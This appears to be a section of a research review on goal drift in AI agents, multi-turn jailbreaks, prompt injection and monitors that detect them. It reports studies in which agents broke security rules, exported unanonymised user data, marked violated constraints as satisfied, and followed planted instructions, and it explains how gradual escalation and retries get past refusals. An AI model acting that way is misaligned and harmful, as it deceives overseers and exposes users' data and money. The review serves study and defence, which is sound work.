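Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested how much such preferences matter by running each conflict in both directions. A coding agent received 12 programming requests in random order and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. In one version, the rule required the agent to write passwords into the code for convenience, and the files contained comments criticising this as insecure. In the other, the rule prohibited the practice, and the comments supported it as convenient. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that external auditors had found a critical problem. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs per condition.

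GPT-5 mini and Haiku generally broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy much more often than rules that protected them. The clearest case was a rule that required GPT-5 mini to skip a repeated login check to save time. After reading comments in favour of the check, the model broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. A separate language model, which counted only deliberate violations, put the rate at 0% at the start and 100% by the ninth request. Grok, by contrast, acted against privacy after reading comments about the value of complete data. It exported user records without anonymising them and mentioned this in its messages.

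Haiku rarely broke a rule over the same 12 requests when there were no comments, so length alone does not explain these results. But the number of arguments grew with the number of requests, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a long conversation under pressure from that of repeated persuasion. The pressure accumulated, but each comment argued openly against the rule, whereas no single turn does so in a stepwise transition.

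Arike and colleagues had also noticed, while designing their messages, that blunt demands worked less well than appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, such as an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. An agent that gives in to such an appeal may have noticed that it conflicts with the task and chosen to follow it anyway, which is different from losing track of the task.

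### Longer conversations without a competing goal

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested models without a competing goal, revealing each task bit by bit. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Across six kinds of task, fifteen models performed 39% worse on average than when they received all the information at once.

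Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only a little worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. They tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on the wrong answer. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so it does not require a long history. Although the information arrives gradually, the goal never changes and the model keeps working on it, so this poor performance is only loosely related to goal drift.

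Later work supports the finding but disputes the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what users intend rather than lack the ability to solve the tasks. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report results that fit this view. They trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to a complete one, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. In September, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extended the test to questions that require several facts. Performance fell whether or not the model could retrieve documents, and it fell most with the strongest retrieval method.

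*ToolTurns* (November 2026) covers newer agents that use tools. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. It scored about 65% on the first follow-up, so it partly recovered on the second. The other models' scores also fell most at the first follow-up. This pattern does not fit drift that builds up steadily. However, the model that graded the answers did not see tool results from earlier in the conversation, so it may have marked some correct follow-up answers as unsupported.

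The decline was much steeper in DRIFT-Bench, the test in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026). Users asked for a schedule, a seating plan or the solution to a logic puzzle, and added one to three constraints per turn for up to ten turns. Nothing pushed the model to abandon earlier constraints. Even with automatic feedback on its errors, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% correct at turn one to 40% at turn ten. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 6%.

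Kawada distinguishes two kinds of error. In a contradiction, the system's list of constraints becomes impossible to satisfy. In "satisfiable drift", the list is consistent but the answer violates it, as when an assistant confirms that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday and then schedules him for Tuesday. After the feedback, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were satisfiable drift. A program that checks only the list would miss these errors.

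Kawada concludes that the models forget their commitments, but the experiment's design makes that hard to establish. The constraints in every problem were compatible, so a contradiction could arise only when the software recorded a constraint wrongly, and most errors were bound to count as drift. The task also gets harder with each turn. If gpt-oss-120b had an independent 93% chance of satisfying each turn's constraints, it would satisfy the constraints from all ten turns 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives 4%. These figures are close to the measured 40% and 6%, so much of the decline could occur even if the models broke old constraints no more often than new ones.

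Abruptly changing the subject also seems to have little effect over a few turns. For *PrivDrift*, Maldonado Romero (2026) created 1,000 conversations in which a user reveals a phone number, email address, credit card number or US Social Security number. After zero to six turns on unrelated subjects, a new message requests that information, either neutrally, with a reason or urgently. At least one of the three requests succeeded in 38.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1, 47.7% with gpt-oss-120b and 54.6% with Qwen3-VL-235B.

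The number of unrelated turns had almost no association with leaks, with a Cramér's *V* between 0.07 and 0.11, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one. The type of secret had a much stronger association, between 0.59 and 0.77. The models almost always withheld Social Security and card numbers but often gave out phone numbers and email addresses. The leaks show that information remains available after a change of topic, though the average conversation was only about 480 tokens long. They are weaker evidence about whether models keep to a task, because a user who asks for a phone number they gave earlier should normally get it.

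### Separating pressure from length

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) compared six-turn conversations with and without pressure from the user. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget. In one condition, the user only said "Continue" between drafts. In another, the user escalated the pressure with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". A language model then graded, on a scale from 0 to 4, how well each final proposal met its constraints.

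Proposals written under pressure scored about a third of a point lower than those written after the neutral messages. Length therefore cannot explain the whole effect, although the neutral message "Continue" may itself encourage a model to add things. In a smaller set scored by people, 7.7% of single-draft proposals had a clear violation, compared with 36.6% of those written under pressure.

Kruthof also asked the models to restate the brief after each of the first five turns, in a separate copy of the conversation, and they did so almost perfectly. The table shows how often a model restated the constraints correctly but then stretched or broke at least one in its final proposal under pressure. The percentages depend heavily on which model did the grading.

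| Model | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

These rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway. With Claude Opus 4.6 as grader, GPT-5.4's average score was almost the same under pressure as in a single draft, while Llama's fell by 0.70 points and Sonnet's by 0.64. In most of the failures Opus identified, the model stretched a constraint, for example by slightly exceeding a budget, rather than violating it outright.

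The pressure grew over several turns, but in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the one model where Kruthof could trace a decline, most of the decline came right after the first push. The model failed to meet all the constraints in 42.1% of runs at turn one, before any pressure, 78.9% at turn two, after the first push, and 86.8% by turn five. GPT-5.4 showed no such jump.

The models were also poor at checking their own compliance. Kruthof found 229 cases in which a commercial model had departed from a constraint and still included it in its final checklist. In 223 of them, the model marked the constraint as satisfied. Asking an agent to repeat its task or to say whether it had complied would therefore miss this kind of drift. Some of the departures may be reasonable responses to the user's latest request, since someone who asks for another component may be willing to spend more. But the models almost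 never told the user about the conflict.

### Does drift level off, and do reminders help?

Dongre and colleagues increased the pressure more gradually. On every turn, their models had to rewrite a passage in a formal academic tone, with exactly three bullet points and 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user asked for a slightly more conversational version, then a personal anecdote, and then stronger changes of style. Each request conflicted with the rules a little more than the one before.

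The researchers measured drift as the difference between a model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference. Their measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as their predictions differ. They describe its value *D* at each turn with the equation

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ,

where *g* is the model's systematic tendency to move closer to or further from the reference, *η* is random variation and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. To estimate where the divergence settles, they fitted a simpler equation to the change from one turn to the next:

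*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* *D*ₜ + noise.

The equation predicts that divergence *D* will change by an average of *a* + *bD* on the next turn. If *b* is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above *D*\* = −*a*/*b* and rise when it is below. For LLaMA 3.1 8B without reminders, *a* was 29.202 and *b* was −1.432, so *D*\* was 20.4. At a divergence of 25, the equation predicts a fall of about 6.6 on the next turn. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit.

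The divergence stayed within a limited range, but a negative *b* does not show that anything pulls a drifting model back. Unrelated random draws around a fixed average would give a *b* of −1, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. Three of the six fitted values of *b* lie between −0.96 and −1.05. Another, for LLaMA 3.1 8B with reminders, is −2.44, which would make each departure from *D*\* 44% larger than the last and on the opposite side, so the level would not be stable. The measure also mixes drift with style, since a model that writes differently from GPT-4.1 from the first turn will have a high, steady score without drifting. Eight turns are too few to show what happens over hundreds.

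The researchers tested reminders on models that played customers of an online shop or an airline, not on the agents serving them. The conversations put no deliberate pressure on the models. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% across three models. Another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose by 16% to 27%, for example from 2.69 to 3.42 out of 5 for LLaMA 3.1 70B. In the fitted equations, reminders lowered *D*\* from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

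Reminding models of the task has also had mixed results. When Kruthof had models go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4, the share of runs in which the model knew a constraint but didn't meet it fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B. It barely changed for Llama and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kawada added the full list of constraints to the prompt at every turn. This raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and made no significant difference for Qwen3-32B. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, possibly because the list didn't help enough to make up for the prompt space it used.

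A reminder should help most when a model has lost track of its goal, and less when it can still state the goal but gives more weight to something else. The stronger prompt in the stock-trading test may have worked better because it also told the agent to ignore the competing goal. For the Denver agent, "Don't book anything until the March report is finished" might work better than "You are preparing the March expense report".

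### Drift with no user involved

An agent working alone can also lose track of its task while pursuing one of the task's subgoals. In Shen and colleagues' example, the agent that kept searching for the same film had no user to distract it and no opposing goal. They describe a similar problem in groups where one agent checks the others' answers. The checker may focus so much on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt that it repeatedly rejects correct ones, and the group never finishes.

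Shen and colleagues did not report how often agents drift, but they measured how much a second model could help by watching the agent and stepping in. Before training, this supervisor improved results on seven sets of questions by an average of 1.84 points. After training, it improved them by 6.66 points while intervening slightly less than once per task. In a group of five agents, the untrained supervisor made results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points. These gains suggest that drift hurts performance, although a supervisor could also help by giving a good idea to an agent that was still on task.

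The longest runs come from Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business. These runs can exceed 20 million tokens, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up.

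The average performance of several agents can fall gradually even if each one abandons its task abruptly, as long as they do so at different steps. The steady rise in rule-breaking that Saebo and colleagues found across ten runs could have come about this way, so it does not show that any single agent drifted gradually.

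## What do multi-turn attacks and prompt injections show about gradual change?

In a multi-turn attack, the user wants something the model would refuse if asked directly, so they work toward it over several messages while trying to hide where the conversation is going. In most experiments on goal drift, nobody tried to hide this. A jailbreak is any attempt to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

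Multi-turn attacks exploit defences that have the same weakness as an alarm that compares only neighbouring turns. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) points out that most defences against jailbreaks assume the warning sign lies in a single prompt. When a user spreads a harmful aim over several messages, each can look harmless, and the last may be harmful only because of what came before it. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of escalation with a 1966 study by Freedman and Fraser, which found that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one.

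A successful attack is different from goal drift. A model's refusals come from its training and apply in every conversation, while a task such as the March expense report is stated only in a few words near the start of one conversation. The attacker's aim also stays the same throughout. An attack therefore tests whether a model recognises where a conversation is heading more than whether it keeps to a task.

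### One message or many

In 2024, Zou and colleagues retrained a small Llama model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Single-message attacks of kinds that the training had not covered succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model with automated attacks that escalated gradually. The model refused all ten of the study's forbidden requests when asked directly, but when each request was the target of 20 gradual attacks, 54.2% of the attacks succeeded.

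Later tests covered many more models. Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found weaknesses in all of them (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*). For *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) then tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows the success rates for nine of the models.

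| Model | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
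| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often than single-prompt attacks against some models, but less often against Amazon's three Nova models. Each test had its own set of prompts, which may help explain why longer conversations didn't always make attacks more successful. Conley and Chang chose prompts partly for their difficulty, and describe their design as comparative rather than causal. They also tested the models without the filters and instructions that finished products usually add.

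The same data give a reason to doubt that small steps are the main reason multi-turn attacks work. Conley and Chang compared five attack strategies across 15 models. Gradual escalation had the lowest success rate, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a strategy's success depends on how well the attacker carries it out, and attacks using the other four strategies may also have moved in small steps.

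Developers now report multi-turn tests in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers probed the model over several turns, adapting to its answers. Astra resisted them better than OpenAI's earlier models did, even without the extra safeguards used in the public product. OpenAI had not used these attacks in training, so training on them does not explain the improvement. OpenAI also reports that, in separate tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

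Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. So resistance to single harmful requests can get worse while resistance to multi-turn attacks stays about the same.

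### Small steps or repeated tries?

Some researchers argued in 2025 that much of the multi-turn advantage comes from repetition. A model's replies vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed another time, and someone who sends ten messages has more chances than someone who sends one. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

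1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Repeated tries alone could raise the attack success rate against the hardened Llama model from 3.8% to 54.2%, without any benefit from small steps. Each multi-turn attack could use up to ten turns and ten retries, or about 20 messages. If each of 20 independent tries had a 3.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed 54% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured. The close match is partly luck, because the two rates come from different studies with different attacks, and many messages in an escalating conversation prepare for a request instead of making one.

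Real attempts are not independent, however. Prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads, provides a clear example. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. A single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. A model that resists an attack in one situation will often resist it again, so later attempts add less than the formula predicts. The same probably applies to the Llama model, so repetition would explain less of the gap than the calculation suggests.

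The attacker can also learn from each reply. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that one method may outperform another because it writes better prompts, has a larger search budget, or makes better decisions about when to retry, change direction or stop. Most published methods combine these, so their overall success rates don't show which one helped.

Retries can make an attack look more gradual than it was. If an attacker discards the messages that the model refuses, the finished transcript contains only steps that the model accepted. A reader may conclude that the attack worked because it was gradual, although the attacker may have found those steps by trying several larger ones first.

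*MultiBreak* (2026) removes some of this advantage by allowing only one attempt at each attack. It finds that multi-turn conversations succeed more often than single prompts written for the same harmful aims. This is evidence that repeating whole attacks doesn't fully explain the difference. But a separate program generated the single prompts, which may have been weaker, and even one conversation gives the model several chances to make a mistake.

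Another comparison in *MultiBreak* is harder to interpret because it selects the categories of harm in which single prompts did worst. Six-turn conversations did better there, but some of those categories will have had low single-prompt scores by chance, and any second test would tend to produce higher scores.

### What happens inside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for a cause other than the number of tries. They first recorded the internal activity of the original and hardened Llama models as each processed 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful answers to single requests. For each model, they trained a small classifier to use this activity to label each token as part of a harmless or harmful answer. The classifiers were right on more than 99% of the tokens held out from training.

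The researchers then took five conversations in which an attack had succeeded, kept the final, harmful answer the same, and varied how much of the earlier conversation came before it. The classifiers usually labeled many more of the answer's tokens as harmful when the models received only the last exchange than when the models received the full history. With the full history, the models' activity for the same words looked more like their activity for harmless answers.

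Repeated attempts can't explain this, because the answer is the same in every version and no one is trying again. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message keeps the model in a state associated with harmless requests, so it complies, and its answer then becomes part of the context for the next message. By the end, the model has everything it needs to produce the harmful answer but still represents that answer as benign.

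In most of the conversations, the sharpest drop came when the researchers added just one earlier exchange. Much of the effect can therefore come from the exchange immediately before the request. This fits the idea that models rely heavily on recent turns, but gives less support to the idea that a long, gradual build-up is necessary.

The researchers also put the entire history into a single user message, which removed the signs that the model had written the earlier replies, and the results were nearly identical. For these two models, the content of the conversation seems to matter more than how it is divided into turns or who wrote each part. This weakens one version of the precedent account, in which a model complies with a request in order to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. A precedent might have the same influence when somebody else wrote it.

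The evidence comes from two small models and five conversations, all chosen because the attack worked. The classifiers were trained only on single exchanges, which may be why they labeled some tokens in these longer conversations as harmless. Their high accuracy may also be overstated, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, which could put neighbouring words from one answer in both the training and test sets. The researchers also never compared a gradual history with an abrupt one of the same length. A paragraph of related, harmless-looking text might have the same effect whether the conversation reached it gradually or abruptly.

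### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To isolate the effect of small steps, researchers would need to hold constant the forbidden request, the number of messages, the total length and the judge of success. They would also need to fix every message in advance, at least at first, so that the attacker couldn't adapt.

The conversations could then follow the three patterns from the Denver comparison: a slow shift towards the request, a late jump to it from an unrelated subject, and an early jump to a related subject. A fourth group would consist of the same number of separate tries, each in a new conversation, to measure the effect of repetition alone.

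Suppose that the slow shift succeeded in 40% of conversations, the early jump in 38% and the late jump in 15%. Most of the slow shift's advantage would then come from related context, and very little from the small steps. If the early jump also succeeded in only 15%, the small steps would matter. Letting the attacker respond to refusals in a second round would show how much adaptation adds.

OpenAI's multi-turn test for Astra includes part of this control. It allows the attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. Researchers can then compare two models over the same number of attempts. But each attempt still contains several turns, and without an abrupt version of the test, researchers can't tell whether gradual escalation had any effect of its own.

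### Instructions from someone with no authority

Prompt injection is a different problem because the attacker doesn't have to take part in the conversation. As Sheta and colleagues explain, the attacker's instructions can be in third-party content that the model retrieves while working for someone else. In the Denver case, a hotel's website might contain an instruction for any AI agent that reads it to reserve the most expensive suite.

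The employee's remark about next month's trip was ambiguous because the employee had the authority to request a booking. The hotel's website has no such authority, so an agent that follows an instruction planted there has made a mistake even if the reservation fits the topic. Injections are therefore easier to score than ordinary drift, because researchers only need to check whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, not decide whether the user changed plans.

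A prompt injection can work in a single step, so a high success rate for injections is not evidence that gradual change is dangerous. Injected text that fits the agent's task may be harder to recognise as foreign, but OpenAI's published results don't report it separately from other injections.

Agents have become much better at resisting injections in general. In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to injections in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. A failure rate of 0.21% is low, but an agent may read thousands of pages and messages. If failures were independent, an agent that encountered 330 such injections would have about an even chance of obeying at least one.

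The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks on agents that wrote code, operated computers or used other tools. The attacks tried to make the agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or spend money without permission. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark.

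A model's resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment, without any safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them. A result from one kind of work therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and an agent that moves from sorting receipts to browsing hotel websites may become easier to mislead.

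OpenAI also tested whether agents would take orders from other agents. It gave each agent a browsing task on a computer with no internet connection but access to a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged improper actions, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Astra's results do show that an agent can engage with material unrelated to its task without letting that material redirect it.

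## How well can drift be detected from the course of a conversation?

A separate program can monitor a conversation and raise an alarm when the agent seems to be leaving its task. Trajectory-level detection judges the conversation as a whole instead of each turn alone. Most published detectors look for attacks, since a harmful reply is easier to label than an action the user didn't want, such as a hotel booking. How well their results apply to goal drift depends on whether they measure the topic, the task or harm, and on which harmless conversations the test includes. For example, a detector may have a low false positive rate only because no users in the test gradually changed their plans.

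### Comparing turns by similarity

The simplest detectors need only embeddings and a threshold. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how long models stay consistent under attack, measures the change from one user message to the next as

*D*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ),

where *e*ₜ is the embedding of message *t*. At a steady similarity of 0.9, the change is a harmless-looking 0.1 at every step.

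The study also compares the latest message with an embedding of everything before it. This embedding changes as the conversation does, so once half of the text is about hotels, another message about hotels fits it well. The detector that found only 20% of the topic changes in the TIAGE chats worked in a similar way. Another measure is the total distance travelled so far. It can show that many small steps have added up, but the total also grows when a conversation stays on one subject. After seven steps of 0.1 the total is 0.7, whether the agent has reached April hotels or is still sorting March taxi fares.

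Comparing each turn with a fixed starting point avoids that problem. *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which a model's answers change in tone, compares each answer with both the previous one and the first. The similarity in meaning stays high, as intended, while the wording changes substantially. This suggests that embeddings could miss an agent breaking a rule about tone, such as Dongre and colleagues' requirement for a formal academic style.

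*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares the conversation with the user's stated aim, which comes closer to measuring drift from the task. The software embeds the aim at the start and a summary of the conversation at each later turn, then scores the difference between them from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for opposite directions. In the Denver case, the score would rise as the conversation moved from receipts to hotels, but it would rise just as much if the employee had said "forget the report and book me a room". The framework therefore treats the score as a weak signal that cannot trigger an intervention by itself. It combines the score with measures of the information that has built up over the session and of changes in how readily the model complies.

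### Adding up small warnings

A program can also keep a running total of small deviations. The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954 for industrial inspection. Let *x*(*t*) be a score between 0 and 1 for how far turn *t* seems to be from the task, and let *k* be the amount of deviation to ignore. The running total starts at zero and changes at each turn to

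*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*).

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit. With *k* = 0.3 and a limit of 0.5, each turn that scores 0.4 adds 0.1, so six such turns bring the total from 0 to 0.6 and set off the alarm. An alarm that sounds only when a single turn scores above 0.7 would miss this drift. Both alarms catch a sudden change that scores 0.9, since it adds 0.6 to the total at once.

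If every turn of the Denver conversation from turn 3 onwards scores 0.4, the cumulative alarm sounds at turn 8, just as the agent opens the payment page. But turns 3 and 4, about the odd hotel charge, were part of the work, so the scores might not rise to 0.4 until turn 5. In that case, the total at turn 8 is 0.4, and the alarm sounds at turn 10, perhaps after the agent has paid.

The total falls when the conversation returns to the task. Three turns about the weather at 0.4 raise it to 0.3, and three turns about receipts at 0.2 bring it back to zero, so a short digression does not set off the alarm. A legitimate change of task does. If the employee says "leave the report, let's plan April" and the next six turns score 0.4, the alarm sounds on the sixth. To prevent this, the software would have to detect that the change was valid, reset the total and compare later turns with the new task.

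The choice of *k* also matters. Turns that score 0.29 never add to the total, however many there are. Lowering *k* to 0.2 would catch them, but if ordinary turns about receipts score 0.25, each would add 0.05 to the total, and a harmless conversation would set off the alarm on its 11th turn.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that classical methods look for a shift away from a stable baseline, but each turn of a conversation depends on the earlier ones. It may be better to look for a change in how the next turn follows from those before it.

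*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used CUSUM to detect multi-turn attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. At each turn, the system estimates the risk of a harmful reply from the model's internal activity. It converts the risk to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total. When the total is high but still below the alarm limit, a small additional model simulates the next three turns, eight times with an attacker and eight times with a harmless user. If the simulations with an attacker end with much higher totals than those with a harmless user, the system raises the alarm early.

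On the main test set, the system caught 88.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. It raised the alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply. Without the running total, it caught 93.8% of attacks and raised the alarm 1.49 turns ahead, but it wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. Waiting for evidence to build up therefore reduced false alarms, but the system missed more attacks and gave later warnings. The attacks averaged only about five turns, which left little time to wait.

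GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, each on the same topic as an attack and about as long. A detector can't pass this test just by recognising topics, so the test measures whether it recognises harm. But Yan and colleagues replaced any harmless conversation in which at least one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn. This removed the conversations most likely to cause false alarms, and the procedure didn't ensure that the rest included gradual changes of purpose.

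A cumulative alarm also needs scores that change when the model starts to lose track of the task. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether measures of reasoning quality give early warning of this. Each message in the 100-turn conversations reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly but only about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder.

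The quality measures barely changed as GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. A score for whether consecutive steps of its reasoning contradicted each other fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Şenol suggests that a model with a wrong picture of the warehouse can reason from it coherently, and in the same way every time.

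The decline began at the first turn, so the alarms had no normal period to learn from. Şenol therefore also tested them on conversations in which a correct summary replaced the history. The summary prevented the collapse, and Şenol instead made the questions harder or easier at set points. A cumulative alarm on coherence detected the change in 18 of 54 conversations. An alarm on accuracy did better, but it needs the right answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. In the 14 conversations where both alarms went off, the coherence alarm was first only four times. The test changed the difficulty of the questions rather than the user's goal, and the models are not recent. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on even the hardest questions to be useful in the test.

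Şenol also calculated how little a single conversation can reveal. Suppose that a monitor tracks the share of correct answers over *n* turns. To have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, it needs accuracy to drop by at least

(1.645 *σ*₀ + 0.842 *σ*₁) / √*n*,

where *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. If accuracy is normally 80%, *σ*₀ is 0.4, and the smallest detectable drop over 20 turns is about 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduces it to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. Pooling can tell a company that its agents have got worse, but not which one is about to buy a flight.

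*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes the Intent Drift Score, a running measure that combines semantic, structural and temporal signals to estimate how far a conversation has departed from what the user intended. In tests on dialogue and planning, the score had a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and detected drift earlier than measures of word overlap did.

The score is prefix-monotone, so it can move in only one direction as the conversation gets longer. An agent that checks the weather and then returns to the receipts would keep the drift score it had reached, whereas its CUSUM total would fall. A developer also can't work out from the correlation with human ratings where to set the alarm, or how many legitimate changes of plan it would flag.

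### Classifiers trained on whole conversations

Researchers can also train a classifier on labeled conversations instead of choosing a formula. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, using 98,626 conversations, about half of which were successful attacks. A small language model first turns each message into a summary vector of 768 numbers. A second network then compares these vectors, taking into account who wrote each message and the order of the messages, and can also use individual words. The classifier outputs the probability that the conversation is an attack.

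On 14,038 new conversations, the classifier caught 92.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations, for an F1 of 0.939. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training for the test, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with a simple average of the message vectors, the classifier caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%, so the relations between messages evidently carried useful information.

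The classifier detects harm and would need changes to detect goal drift. It keeps only the latest 24 turns, so in a longer conversation it does not receive the opening request and cannot compare the agent's work with it.

Some of the harmless conversations include legitimate shifts. Most of the 8,182 came from existing chat collections, but 666 were synthetic and resembled attacks in structure, with features such as topic changes, rising complexity or unusual length. Hu and colleagues give no separate false positive rate for the synthetic conversations. The overall rate of 2.8% amounts to about 230 false alarms. If all of them came from the synthetic conversations, the rate for that group would be about 35%.

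Some of the attacks escalated gradually over as many as 32 turns, while others consisted of a single harmful message inserted late in a harmless conversation. The published results don't give separate detection rates for the two kinds, so it is unclear whether the gradual attacks were harder to detect.

### Reasoning about where the user is heading

Miah and colleagues' defence, TRACE, trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before each reply. The model first lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 kinds that include gradual escalation, splitting a task into innocent-looking parts and claiming authority. It then writes one argument that the user's intentions are harmless and another that they are harmful, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers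 with caution or refuses.

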